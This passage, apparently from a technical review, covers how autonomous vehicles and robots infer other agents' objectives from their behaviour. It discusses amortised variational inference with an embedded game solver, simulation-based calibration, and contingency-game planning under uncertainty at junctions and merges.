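The prior also mattered here. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made it almost uniform, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. Inference also became difficult when the players were almost random or almost perfectly rational. All these results measure how far the estimates were from the true values. They don't test whether the spread of the samples is right, for example whether 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time.

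The second experiment used a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with 3,420 states. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver soup, one wanted to cook it and one wanted both. All were selfish or slightly hostile to their partners. Each method used 1,000 recorded runs to infer what the chefs wanted. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that combined the inferred intrinsic rewards with an altruism level they chose. The last column shows the gap between the remaining chef's results with this partner and with one that used the true rewards, averaged over all altruism levels.

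| Method | Pairs observed | Error in altruism | Error in the chef's results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategies first | 3 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Strategies first | 1 | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.080 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded behaviour | 1 | not estimated | 0.548 |

The direct sampler was too slow for this game. Most of the improvement over MAMQL came from observing all three pairs, since with one pair the errors were much closer to each other.

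With three pairs, the AI partner could be helpful even though it had only seen selfish and hostile chefs. With MAMQL's rewards, raising the AI partner's altruism did not improve the chef's results, and sometimes made them worse. MAMQL had not separated what the chefs wanted from how they felt about one another. If a chef blocks the pot out of spite, such a method may infer that the chef likes standing there. An AI partner that gives this supposed preference a high weight will then help keep the pot blocked.

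## Variational inference with an equilibrium solver inside the model

Amortised inference avoids the repeated game solving that slowed Villin and Dimitrakakis's direct sampler. A network learns in advance from many recorded encounters and then returns an approximate posterior for any new encounter within milliseconds.

Liu and colleagues (2024) infer objectives with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE trains two neural networks together, one to compress data into a hidden variable and the other to reconstruct the data from it. They put a differentiable equilibrium solver into the reconstructing network, so that every reconstruction has to be computed from an objective. Training needs only recordings of the drivers' behaviour, without labels for what they wanted.

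### From a hidden variable to behaviour

The model describes how an observation y comes about:

z ~ N(0, I), θ = d(z), τ = T(θ), y ~ N(h(τ), Σ).

The hidden variable z is a list of independent standard normal numbers (16 of them in the junction tests) with no physical meaning. The decoder network d turns z into an objective parameter θ. The rest of the model is the same as before, with T solving the game, h extracting what the sensors measure and Σ describing the measurement errors. An ordinary VAE maps z to y with a network alone, but here the network must output something the solver can use, such as a goal position, which an engineer or a planner can also read.

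A second network, the encoder, takes y and returns the mean and covariance of a Gaussian q(z | y), which approximates the true distribution of z given y. Passing samples from this Gaussian through the decoder gives samples from the approximate posterior over θ.

A Gaussian over z can give a several-peaked distribution over θ because the decoder may be steep in some places and flat in others. Take the earlier example in which half of drivers prefer about 6 metres per second and half about 14. This decoder curve reproduces that prior exactly:

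| z | −1.5 | −0.67 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ (m/s) | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.75 | 12.25 | 14.0 | 15.1 |

The preferred speed jumps by 4.5 metres per second between z = −0.05 and z = 0.05. Only 4% of draws from N(0, 1) fall in that interval, and the rest land in the slow or the fast group. If the encoder returns N(0, 1), the posterior has the same two peaks as the prior. If it returns a narrow Gaussian around z = 0.5, the posterior has a single peak near 13.7 metres per second.

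### A bound to maximise

Training should make the recorded observations probable under the model, which means maximising ln p(y) on average over the recordings. Computing p(y) directly is still intractable, but the encoder offers a way around this. Jain and colleagues multiply and divide by q(z | y) inside the integral:

ln p(y) = ln ∫ p(y | z) p(z) dz

= ln E[p(y | z) p(z) / q(z | y)]

≥ E[ln p(y | z) + ln p(z) − ln q(z | y)].

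The expectation E is over values of z drawn from the encoder's Gaussian. The last step holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. For 1 and 4, for instance, the logarithm of the average is 0.92 and the average of the logarithms is 0.69.

The last line is the evidence lower bound, and training maximises it over the weights of both networks. Since p(y | z) p(z) equals p(z | y) p(y), the bound can also be written as

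ln p(y) − E[ln q(z | y) − ln p(z | y)].

The subtracted term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the encoder's Gaussian to the true posterior over z. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Raising the bound therefore makes the data more probable, brings the encoder closer to the true posterior, or both.

Liu, whose 2023 thesis contains the first version of the method, arranges the same terms differently:

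E[ln p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first part measures how well the decoded objectives reproduce the recording. If the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, it is the negative squared distance between predicted and measured motion, up to constants. The second part penalizes departures from the prior. If z has one dimension and the encoder returns mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

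This version makes it clear that the encoder should return the prior when an observation is uninformative. When the rear car is stuck behind a car travelling at 4 metres per second, nearly every z gives the same predicted motion, so the first part hardly depends on the encoder. That leaves the penalty, which is lowest when the encoder returns the prior's values, μ = 0 and σ = 1.

### One training step

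Each evaluation of the bound needs a random draw of z, and a program can't differentiate a random draw with respect to the encoder's weights. The standard remedy is the reparameterisation trick, which draws the randomness separately:

z = μ(y) + L(y)ε, with ε ~ N(0, I),

where L is a matrix square root of the encoder's covariance. Once ε is fixed, z is an ordinary function of the encoder's output. In one dimension, z rises by 1 for each unit of μ and by ε for each unit of σ.

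A training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick an observation y from the dataset.
2. Run the encoder to get μ(y) and L(y).
3. Draw ε and compute z.
4. Run the decoder to get θ.
5. Solve the game for θ and compare the predicted motion with y.
6. Work backwards from the bound to both networks' weights and adjust them.

Suppose y comes from a rear car measured at 13.5 metres per second, with the front car at 17 and a typical measurement error of 0.5. The encoder returns μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, and ε is 0.5, so z is 0.5. A half-trained decoder maps this to θ = 12. The rear driver is free, so the solver predicts a speed of 12, which rises by 1 for each unit of θ. The log-likelihood has a slope of (13.5 − 12)/0.5² = 6 with respect to θ. The update changes the decoder so that z = 0.5 gives a higher θ, and changes the encoder to give more probability to values of z that decode to a higher θ.

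The solver uses implicit differentiation to compute the factor of 1 in this calculation, which is the derivative of behaviour with respect to the objective. If the rear car were stuck behind a front car travelling at 10, this derivative would be zero, and the recording would provide no gradient for correcting the speed the decoder assigns to z = 0.5. But the whole dataset shares one decoder, so recordings of unblocked drivers can still correct it.

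For the junction tests, Liu and colleagues simulated 560 encounters and cut them into 34,600 observations of 15 time steps each. Training took 14 hours and went through the data 100 times. At one game per observation in each pass, that is about 3.5 million games, or nearly 70 per second.

### At run time

After training, the observing agent runs the encoder once, then draws any number of values of z and decodes them without solving any games. Drawing 1,000 samples takes about 7 milliseconds, whereas a particle filter with 1,000 particles would have to solve 1,000 games. Liu and colleagues also tested the VAE at a junction with three other drivers, where it inferred all three goals about 150 times per second. They demonstrated this in one encounter and did not measure its accuracy there.

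Inference is fast because it no longer runs the solver, but this also means that no step at run time checks the sampled objectives against the observation. If an observation is unlike anything in the training data, the result may be badly wrong without any sign of it.

Liu found this in a test with a single driver. The training speeds ranged from about 0.2 to 17.9 metres per second. The network gave a wide distribution for speeds below this range, which is reasonable, but a narrow distribution in the wrong place for speeds above it. An observing agent could guard against this error by solving the game for a few samples and checking whether any of them reproduces the behaviour it observed.

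Ordinary use can also produce observations unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues generated that data from encounters in which both players knew each other's objectives. At run time, the observing agent acts on inferred objectives, so it drives differently, and the other driver reacts to that. A change to the road layout or the cost function would probably require retraining.

### Adding a camera

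When a car has just come into view, there is no past behaviour to learn from, but a camera image may already show that it is signalling. Jain and colleagues extend the method to use such images. Images are hard to fit into the original model because nothing in the game determines a car's colour or the weather, and the same manoeuvre can produce many different pictures. They therefore add a second decoder, which maps z to a predicted image without going through θ or the solver.

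Each observation now consists of a trajectory and an image, which the model treats as independent once z is given. The bound gains one term:

E[ln p(trajectory | z) + ln p(image | z) + ln p(z) − ln q(z | trajectory, image)].

The shared z connects images to objectives. If blue cars in the data always turn left, a value of z that reproduces both parts of such a recording must decode to a blue car and to a goal on the left. At run time, the encoder maps an image of a blue car to that region of z, and the first decoder turns it into goals on the left. This works even before the car's movements give the observing agent any evidence of its goal.

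The networks take as input 768 numerical features that DINOv3, an existing vision model, extracts from each image. Jain and colleagues enlarged z to 64 dimensions and used 700 simulated encounters. They note that forecasting networks for driving generally take maps or images as extra inputs but do not include them in a shared hidden variable. The shared variable is most useful when one kind of data may be missing.

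In one example from Jain and colleagues, the camera image is less informative. A fifth of the vehicles are trucks, which cannot turn left because of a height limit, and half of the cars turn left. Without the camera, the starting probability of going straight should be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% for every vehicle. With it, the probability should be 100% for a truck and 50% for a car. The trained networks behaved this way, at least in the encounters they show. With the camera, the posterior for a truck had a single peak from the start, while without it the posterior favoured going straight but remained uncertain until the truck had almost passed.

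Jain and colleagues built these links between appearance and intention into the simulation. A network trained on real traffic would learn whatever links its recordings happened to contain. For example, a height limit at one junction might stop trucks from taking a particular turn. A network trained only there would assign high probability to the wrong intentions for trucks at a junction without the limit.

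### What unlabelled recordings can teach

The decoder also has to learn the prior, since passing draws from N(0, I) through it gives the distribution of objectives before any observation. Liu and colleagues fit this prior by matching the model's distribution of behaviour to that of the recordings. They tested the result on a highway version of the two-car example, with the same two groups of drivers and 20,000 simulated observations. The learned prior was close to the true one, although the training data never included the rear drivers' preferred speeds.

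The test design made preferred speeds easier to infer because the front cars' speeds were spread evenly between 0 and 20, so a driver who preferred 14 was unobstructed in about 30% of recordings. If no front car had exceeded 10, drivers who preferred 11, 14 or 18 would all have produced the same recordings. The data would have shown that about half of drivers wanted to go faster than 10, but not how much faster.

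A person writing a prior by hand could reflect this ignorance with a wide distribution above 10, but nothing in VAE training requires one. A decoder could put the entire fast group at 11 or at 18 and match the recordings perfectly either way, and the choice would depend on the networks' starting weights and the path of training. The posterior for a blocked driver could then be narrow, with no indication that the location of its peak was arbitrary. The learned prior is reliable only where differences in θ change behaviour somewhere in the data.

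A driver's goal at a junction is easier to learn than the weight they place on keeping away from other cars. An early window of an encounter may fit both directions, but later windows show which way the driver went, so the dataset contains the missing information. The weight is harder to learn because a dataset of uneventful driving may have very few close encounters.

### Where the approximation can fail

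Even if the data identify the prior, the encoder can only return a Gaussian over z, and the true posterior may have another shape. For example, the driver held up at 10 metres per second almost certainly belongs to the fast group, so the true posterior is approximately the positive half of the standard normal distribution, with a sharp edge at zero. A Gaussian that closely matches the posterior above zero also extends below zero, into the slow group, where the bound penalises it heavily.

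With the decoder curve above, the Gaussian that maximises the bound has a mean of about 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. After decoding, the preferred speeds in the fast group are centred on about 14.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.55, compared with the correct values of 14 and 1. The approximation identifies the group but understates the standard deviation within it by nearly half. More dimensions in z may help by giving the networks other ways to arrange the possibilities.

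The mismatch also affects the prior. Because the bound equals ln p(y) minus the encoder's KL divergence from the true posterior, a decoder can raise it by making the data more probable or by making the posteriors easier for a Gaussian to fit. Distorting the prior somewhat may therefore raise the bound by making the posteriors easier to fit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that joint training gives biased results unless the encoder can match the true posterior. They accept this because the alternative is to estimate p(y) from draws of z that are mostly unrelated to y. Training may also stop at a local optimum.

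Both papers suggest improving the deterministic decoder, since it assigns exactly one θ to each z. It is probably a smaller problem than the Gaussian encoder, because a flexible enough function of a Gaussian can approximate almost any distribution over a few numbers, and the junction tests used 16 hidden dimensions for two coordinates. But the decoder is continuous, so its outputs have to cross the space between two separate goals, and a few samples may be goals on the pavement that no driver has.

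A random decoder, such as a diffusion model, could avoid this, but it would make sampling more complicated. At present, z determines θ completely, so once z is known, the observation y gives no further information about θ. If several values of θ were possible for each z, y would help to choose between them, and decoding z without using y again would no longer be correct.

Liu's single-driver test contains a possible case of poor approximation. When a driver's preferred speed was between the two peaks of the prior, the network returned a posterior with more than one peak. Liu describes this posterior as capturing the most likely possibilities under high uncertainty. However, every driver in the training data started at 90% of the preferred speed and reached it within the ten recorded steps. Given the model's assumed measurement error, an exact posterior would have been concentrated close to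 the observed speed. The extra peak may have appeared because the decoder mapped so little of z to speeds between the prior's two peaks. A posterior with several peaks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the uncertainty is right.

### Checking the stated uncertainty

If an observing agent's distribution is calibrated, the driver should turn left in about 30% of the cases where the agent gives a left turn a probability of 30%. Comparing one posterior with one known objective is not enough to test calibration. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a true value will fall outside a correct 95% interval 5% of the time, and that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior. If the posterior is split evenly between left and straight and the driver turns left, that one outcome is almost no evidence about whether the even split was correct.

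The standard check comes from Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. For an inverse game, it would work like this:

1. Draw an objective θ from the prior.
2. Solve the game for θ and add measurement noise to get an observation.
3. Draw L samples from the approximate posterior for that observation.
4. Count how many of the samples are below θ. This count is the rank of θ.

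If the samples come from the exact posterior, every rank from 0 to L should be equally common after many repetitions. Given the observation, the true θ is also a random draw from that posterior, so it is equally likely to land in any position among the samples. For a goal with two coordinates, the check produces one set of ranks for each coordinate.

The histogram has a ∪ shape if the posteriors are too narrow on average, because the true value too often falls below or above nearly all the samples, and a ∩ shape if they are too wide. If the samples tend to be too low, high ranks are too common. For the driver held up at 10, the approximate 90% interval would contain the true speed only about two-thirds of the time, so these cases would add to both ends of the histogram.

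Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues report a calibration check. They show that posteriors are wide for selected uninformative observations and narrow for selected informative ones. This is evidence that the uncertainty changes in the right direction, but not that claims given 90% probability are true about 90% of the time. Better driving decisions are at most indirect evidence of calibration, because a planner can benefit from a posterior that includes more than one possible objective even if the probabilities are wrong.

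The omission is surprising because the check would be quick with this method. A thousand repetitions would require a thousand games, which would take roughly 15 seconds at the speed of training, and sampling would take about 7 seconds more. Talts and colleagues consider about 20 repetitions per histogram bar a good compromise, so a thousand would be enough for 50 bars. A thousand repetitions with Villin and Dimitrakakis's direct sampler, at 6,200 seconds each, would take about 72 days.

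Drawing θ from the learned prior would test whether the encoder correctly inverts the model it was trained with, but would not reveal errors in the prior itself. In a simulation, the researchers know the true distribution of objectives and could draw θ from that instead, which would test the encoder and the learned prior together. Neither check tests whether real drivers play the assumed game, because the simulated drivers always do.

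Modrák (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, notes that earlier implementations of the check could never detect a posterior equal to the prior. An encoder that ignored every observation would therefore pass, with even ranks. The prior is nearly the right answer for a blocked driver, so a useful check has to distinguish an encoder that returns the prior only when appropriate from one that always returns it.

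Modrák's remedy is to also rank quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood. For each simulated observation, the checker computes p(y | θ) for the true objective and for every sample, then ranks the true objective's likelihood among the samples'. If the samples came from the prior, most would fit an informative observation worse than the true objective, and high ranks would be too common. This check requires solving a game for every sample. With 99 samples and a thousand repetitions, that is about 100,000 games, or 24 minutes at the speed of training.

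### Networks with a fixed number of forecasts

Other researchers have put games inside neural networks without trying to obtain a posterior. *Energy-based potential games for joint motion forecasting and control* (Diehl and colleagues, 2023) uses the solution of a potential game as part of a network that proposes trajectories. *Nashformer* (Lidard and colleagues, 2023) uses a game solver to refine the predictions of a transformer network. Jain and colleagues report that in both cases the game structure improved forecasts on recordings of real people. The structured VAE has so far been tested only on simulated drivers who play the assumed game, so it has no comparable result.

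Jain and colleagues object that these networks output a fixed number of trajectories and have no clear Bayesian interpretation. The fixed number matters little at a junction with three exits, but more for a preferred speed, which can take any value. Unlike a list of trajectories, samples of θ also let the observing agent predict how the other driver would respond to a different plan, by solving the game again with the same θ.

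The gap is smaller in practice. Liu and colleagues group the 1,000 samples into two clusters before planning at the junction, because their planner accepts only a small number of hypotheses.

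## Planning when several objectives remain possible

An observing agent with a posterior still has to choose an action. Suppose it is approaching a junction where an oncoming driver may go straight on (70% probability) or turn left across its path (30%). The agent can keep its speed, slow down or stop. The invented penalties below combine delay, hard braking and danger on a single scale.

| Action | Driver goes straight (70%) | Driver turns left (30%) | Expected cost |
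| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep speed | 0 | 40 | 12 |
| Slow down | 3 | 10 | 5.1 |
| Stop | 8 | 8 | 8 |

### The peak, the average and the worst case

A planner that uses the MAP estimate acts as if the most probable objective were certain. Here it predicts that the driver will go straight, so it keeps its speed. A planner that minimises expected cost weights each outcome by its probability and slows down. A worst-case planner compares the largest possible cost of each action (40, 10 and 8) and stops.

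If the observing agent knew the driver's direction, slowing down would never be its best action. A MAP planner therefore never slows down, and switches from keeping its speed to stopping when the probability of a left turn passes 50%. The expected-cost planner keeps its speed when that probability is below about 9%, slows down when it is between about 9% and 71%, and stops when it is higher. The worst-case planner stops even if the probability is one in a thousand.

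A continuous posterior creates another problem for MAP planning, because the highest peak may not contain the most probability. Suppose the possible destinations lie along a line, with 70% of the probability spread around one destination with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and 30% around another with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The second peak is higher, so the MAP planner would prepare for the less probable destination.

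Expected-cost planning avoids this, but it depends on accurate probabilities, including small ones. If keeping speed in front of a left-turning driver cost 400 instead of 40, the planner should keep its speed only when the probability of a left turn is below about 0.8%. A posterior that gives 0.5% when the correct figure is 2% would make the planner wrongly keep its speed. A worst-case planner needs only a list of possible objectives, so this error does not affect it. In dense traffic, however, some driver could nearly always do something dangerous, so a worst-case planner might never move.

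Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, compared planning for the most likely objective with planning to minimise expected cost. They simulated a junction and a merge 500 times each, drawing the other drivers' preferred speeds from a distribution with two peaks. Each planner replanned every two seconds for ten seconds, using either a fixed belief or one updated from the other cars' movements.

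| Planner | Junction: closest distance (m) | Junction: acceleration (m/s²) | Merge: closest distance (m) | Merge: acceleration (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely objective, fixed belief | 2.39 | 0.99 | 2.12 | 0.34 |
| Expected cost, fixed belief | 2.83 | 0.87 | 2.35 | 0.29 |
| Most likely objective, updated belief | 2.87 | 0.84 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| Expected cost, updated belief | 2.95 | 0.82 | 2.32 | 0.28 |

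Expected-cost planning kept the cars further apart on average and used gentler acceleration. However, updating the belief reduced its distance advantage from 0.44 to 0.08 metres at the junction and from 0.23 to 0.12 metres in the merge. A planner that soon learns the true objective has less need to prepare for the others. Rare collisions may also not show up in average distances, and Liu and colleagues found fewer collisions with expected-cost planning than with MAP planning.

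### A shared start and separate continuations

The table at the start of this section is for a choice that can't be changed later, but the driver's direction will soon become visible. The observing agent could slow down for one second, then speed up again if the driver goes straight or stop if the driver turns left. If the total cost is 1 when the driver goes straight and 8.5 when the driver turns left, the expected cost is 3.25, compared with 5.1 for slowing down throughout.

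Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, turn this idea into a game. It contains one copy of the other agent for each hypothesis about its objective. The observing agent has a trajectory τ_θ for each hypothesis θ, and the matching copy has a trajectory τ′_θ. If b(θ) is the probability of θ and J is the observing agent's cost, the observing agent chooses all its trajectories together to

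minimise Σ b(θ) J(τ_θ, τ′_θ), with the same controls under every θ before time t_b.

Here t_b is the branching time, after which the observing agent expects to know the true objective. Each copy minimises its own cost, given the observing agent's trajectory for that hypothesis. A solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium between the observing agent and all the copies.

The pedestrian therefore reacts to whichever of the car's two plans matches the direction they want to cross, left or right. The two hypotheses affect each other only through the shared stretch, when the car's movements have to suit both.

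The KKT conditions for this game form a mixed complementarity problem, as in an ordinary driving game, but with extra multipliers for the shared stretch. Standard solvers can therefore find a local equilibrium.

Safety limits must hold under every hypothesis, however improbable, so the method combines expected cost with a form of worst-case planning. The uncertainty is one-sided, since the other agent knows its own objective and responds to the observing agent's plan for that objective. In the game, the belief stays fixed until t_b and is certain afterwards. Real beliefs change gradually, but modelling every possible change would generally make the game intractable.

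If t_b is at the first time step, the plans for the different hypotheses are independent, and the observing agent has to pick one of them, as in MAP planning. If t_b is at the end of the planning period, the agent has a single plan that must work for every hypothesis throughout.

### When to branch

If the branching time is too early, the planner relies on information it won't yet have. At the junction, it might plan to keep its speed for now and stop later if the driver turns left. The planned cost is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, lower than for any other option. But if the driver's direction becomes clear only after the last chance to brake, the expected cost is 12.

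Branching too late is wasteful because the planner keeps preparing for possibilities it will soon be able to rule out. A planner that expects never to learn the driver's direction slows down throughout, at an expected cost of 5.1 instead of 3.25. In practice it would replan as the driver's direction became clear and recover some of the difference, but its first moves would still be too cautious.

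Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time from the entropy of the belief,

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log_K b(θ),

where K is the number of hypotheses. The entropy is 1 when all the hypotheses are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. The rule uses the trajectories that the planner predicted at the previous step:

1. Take one hypothesis and suppose that the other agent follows its predicted trajectory exactly.
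2. Update the belief with each predicted position, using Bayes' rule.
3. Record the first time step at which the entropy is at most 0.25.
4. Repeat this for the other hypotheses and use the latest of the recorded times.

With two hypotheses, an entropy of 0.25 means that one of them has a probability of about 96%. Suppose the paths for going straight and turning left are 0.1 metres apart after one time step, 0.2 after two, and so on, and the other driver typically deviates from a predicted path by 0.25 metres. Starting from even odds, the belief in the correct hypothesis would reach about 92% after four steps and 99% after five, so the plan would branch at the fifth step.

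This calculation is fast because it requires no new games. But it ignores randomness in the other agent's movements, so the belief sometimes takes longer to settle than the rule predicts. Peters and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.25 because it performed best in their simulations. With a lower threshold, plans branch later and are more cautious.

They tested the planner in two simulated scenarios. In one, a car approached a pedestrian who might be heading for either side of the road. In the other, a car was trying to overtake another car that might change lanes. They ran each scenario from 70 starting positions, with five levels of noise in the other agent's behaviour. Each run lasted six seconds, and the planner computed a new five-second plan every 0.2 seconds.

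Two of the planners made a single prediction, one from the most probable hypothesis and the other from constant velocity. They failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed in fewer than 1% of runs at every noise level. Among the safer planners, the contingency game with the entropy rule had lower costs than both the planner that assumed the objective would never become known and a contingency game that always assumed certainty at the next step. A version that was given the time when the uncertainty would end did better still, so a more accurate estimate of the branching time would help.

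Always expecting certainty at the next step was safe, probably because each new plan must still contain a safe continuation for every hypothesis. As a car nears the last point where it could stop, this requirement forces it to brake, so the overoptimism usually leads to late, hard braking instead of a collision. The protection can fail if staying safe under one hypothesis requires a different immediate action from staying safe under another.

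### Drivers who reveal themselves at different times

With several other agents, a single branching time is too early for some or too late for others. A car may be able to infer the nearest pedestrian's objective within a second, while another pedestrian has not started moving. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own branching time. The plan becomes a tree that splits when the first pedestrian's objective should be clear, and each branch splits again when the second's should be.

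To solve the larger game, they use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It solves a separate game for each combination of objectives in parallel, then averages the trajectories over the stretches they must share. It repeats both steps, penalising departures from the average, until the trajectories roughly match over those stretches.

One test of separate branching times used a robot that had to pass two people, each with two possible objectives. The second person started moving 6 to 10 time steps late. In 100 pairs of runs, with the same starting conditions and noise within each pair, separate branching times raised the success rate from 66% to 94%, where success meant passing both people in time without breaking the safety limits. In the 62 pairs where both planners succeeded, separate branching times lowered the cost by 15% and variation in the controls by 26%.

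These figures also imply that the planner with one branching time succeeded in four of the six runs where the new planner failed, although Lechardoy and colleagues write that that planner also fails in most of the difficult cases. In some of the new planner's failures, the robot stopped near a person and could no longer find a permissible way past. In others, ADMM had not converged and the robot broke the safety limits. Both planners were limited to eight ADMM rounds per step, so the comparison may partly reflect how well each converged in those rounds.

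The average solving time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step, but each step of the simulation lasted 0.2 seconds, so the planner was still too slow to run in real time. In a single demonstration with four uncertain cars and 16 combinations of objectives, the median solving time was 2.14 seconds.

### One function to minimise

The original contingency game is slow because its solver has to satisfy the optimality conditions of every agent and copy at once. According to Peters and colleagues, solving time generally grows with the cube of the game's size. Going from one uncertain driver to four, each with two possible objectives, would raise the number of hypotheses from two to 16 and multiply the solving time by about 500, even before counting the additional cars.

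Huang and colleagues avoid this by showing that some contingency games are potential games, which a solver can handle as a single minimisation. The earlier game on a line, with costs x² + (x − y)² for player 1 and (y − θ)² + (y − x)² for player 2, is a simple example. Minimising the single function

x² + (y − θ)² + (x − y)²

gives exactly the same two conditions for x and y, because each player's choice affects this function and the player's own cost by the same amount. For a contingency game, the function adds up such expressions over all hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

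The method works only if the cost of an interaction is the same for both agents. It can still represent a driver who is more aggressive than others, since placing less weight on safety is equivalent to placing more weight on everything else. But it cannot represent a pursuit, where one agent wants to be close and the other wants to get away.

In a simulated two-car overtaking game, the new method reduced solving time from 0.275 to 0.006 seconds with two hypotheses, and from 22.8 to 0.059 seconds with ten. Some of the speedup comes from parallel computing, since the method ran a separate process on a server for each version of each car.

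Huang and colleagues' method is also faster partly because its requirements are weaker. It uses penalties to keep the cars apart and to keep the plans together before the branching time, whereas Peters and colleagues impose strict limits. The penalty for getting too close is weighted by the probability of the hypothesis, so a collision under a hypothesis with 1% probability counts a hundredth as much as a certain one. The planner therefore loses the worst-case protection of the original game.

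### Where the hypotheses come from

Both methods need a short list of possible objectives, but a posterior over a goal position or preferred speed is usually continuous. Liu and colleagues get a list by grouping samples into clusters. Huang and colleagues instead use fixed points. In their example, the distribution of a driver's preferred speed has peaks at 2.5 and 3.5 metres per second, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. They use the two peaks and the speeds one and two standard deviations either side of each, which gives ten points.

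Representing a cluster by a single hypothesis discards the variation among its members. If a group of drivers has preferred speeds with a mean of 14 metres per second and a standard deviation of 1, a single hypothesis at 14 ignores the roughly 2% who prefer more than 16. A safety limit that holds for a driver who prefers 14 may fail for them, so "safe under every hypothesis" covers only the hypotheses that remain on the list.

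Using too few clusters can remove an important possibility. Suppose a driver has a 48% chance of turning left, a 48% chance of going straight and a 4% chance of turning right, with each destination 20 metres from the centre of the junction. Grouping the samples into two clusters by distance would combine going straight with turning right. The combined cluster's centre would be about 2 metres from the straight-ahead destination, so the planner would not prepare for a right turn.

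Using more points reduces these errors but quickly increases the number of combinations. With ten possible speeds for each of two other drivers, a contingency game has 100 hypotheses and 300 trajectories. Huang and colleagues also solve a version without branching, in which each possible driver has one trajectory that suits the average behaviour of everyone else. This version has 21 trajectories, one for the observing agent and ten for each other driver, and took 0.143 seconds to solve in their junction scenario.

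The list of hypotheses can sometimes come from the rules of the task. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, write a robot's long-term task in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "never share region 1 with the other robot" and "if asked to enter a region, eventually do so". A program uses these rules to compute a strategy, which specifies the moves the robot must avoid and those it must keep making to complete the task. At each moment, the places where the other robot could go next become the hypotheses of a contingency game, and the strategy provides a goal for each one.

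In a test on a real robot, the robot had to enter region 1. Another robot entered the region after 12 seconds and left after 25. Without the contingency game, the first robot went straight in and shared the region. With the game, it anticipated the other robot's move and kept out, then entered sooner once the region was free. The method ran on the robot 20 times per second, but a single encounter is little evidence of how often it succeeds.

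Schweppe and Schmuck describe the framework as ensuring both safety and progress. The logical strategy guarantees that the task can be completed if its assumptions hold, but the motion planner replaces hard limits with penalties to save time, and it applies some rules only when the hypothesis that triggers them is probable enough.

### Acting to find out

In a contingency game, an agent plans for information it expects to receive later, but it does not plan actions to obtain that information. The branching time, when the uncertainty is assumed to end, is fixed while the solver computes the plan, so moving differently cannot make it come sooner within that plan. Dual control removes this restriction by evaluating each action for both what it achieves directly and what it reveals.

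At the junction, the observing agent might edge forward to see whether the other driver gives way. If it knew the driver's direction before choosing, it would keep its speed or stop as appropriate, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Without any information, its lowest expected cost is 5.1, so edging forward is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2.7 to the cost. If the driver's direction will become clear after a second anyway, the contingency plan has an expected cost of 3.25, and edging forward can reduce this by at most 0.85. Deliberate tests are therefore most useful when waiting would reveal little, as with a driver stuck behind a slow car.

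One approach to dual control adds a reward for reducing uncertainty, but someone has to choose the size of that reward. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, use implicit dual control, in which the robot considers how later observations will change its belief when it plans. It prefers an informative action only if the information is expected to help it achieve its own objective, so it would not test a driver whose objective makes no difference to its plans.

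The computation is much harder because each action can lead to several observations, each observation gives a new belief, and the best next action depends on that belief. With three actions and two possible observations per step, there are 7,776 sequences of actions and observations over five steps, and predicting the other agent's responses may require solving a game for each sequence. Peters and colleagues note that approximations using Gaussian beliefs are faster but unsuitable when the belief has several peaks, as it does at the junction.

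A car that edges forward may make another driver brake, but the planner takes the effect on that driver into account only if its cost function includes the driver's interests. Hu and Fisac focus on the robot's own performance but suggest that their approach could be adapted to account for altruism and social coordination.

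## Posterior against point estimate in simulated driving

Planning with a posterior takes more computation than planning with a single estimate, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the driving. Liu and colleagues compared the two at a simulated junction in 2024. Jain and colleagues report the same percentages in their January 2026 article and add experiments with camera images. In both papers, the posterior comes from the VAE with an equilibrium solver in its decoder.

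### The junction and the planners

The observing agent approaches a junction as another car comes towards it. The other driver is equally likely to want to go straight or turn left across the observing agent's path, and the exact goal varies slightly around each destination. The observing agent sees the other car's position and heading over the last 15 time steps. At every step, it infers the other driver's goal again and replans.

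Both cars have the same kind of cost, which for each time step is

‖p − p_goal‖² + 0.1‖u‖² + 400 max(0, d_min − d)³,

where p is the car's position, u its acceleration and steering angle, d the distance between the cars and d_min the smallest distance they should keep. Being half a metre too close costs 50, and being a full metre too close costs 400, as much as being 20 metres from the goal. The cars therefore have a strong reason to stay apart, although this cost sets no strict limit.

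The simulated driver solves this game at every step using both true goals, so it knows where the observing agent is heading. Liu and colleagues trained the VAE on 560 encounters. They then ran 1,500 test trials, varying the observing agent's starting point along its lane so that each car reached the junction first in some trials.

They compared six planners, which differ mainly in what they assume about the other driver's goal:

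- The true-goal planner knows the goal, which makes it a benchmark for the others.
- The expected-cost planner draws 1,000 samples from the posterior, groups them into two clusters and plans for both in a contingency game.
- The MAP planner uses the same posterior but plans only for its peak.
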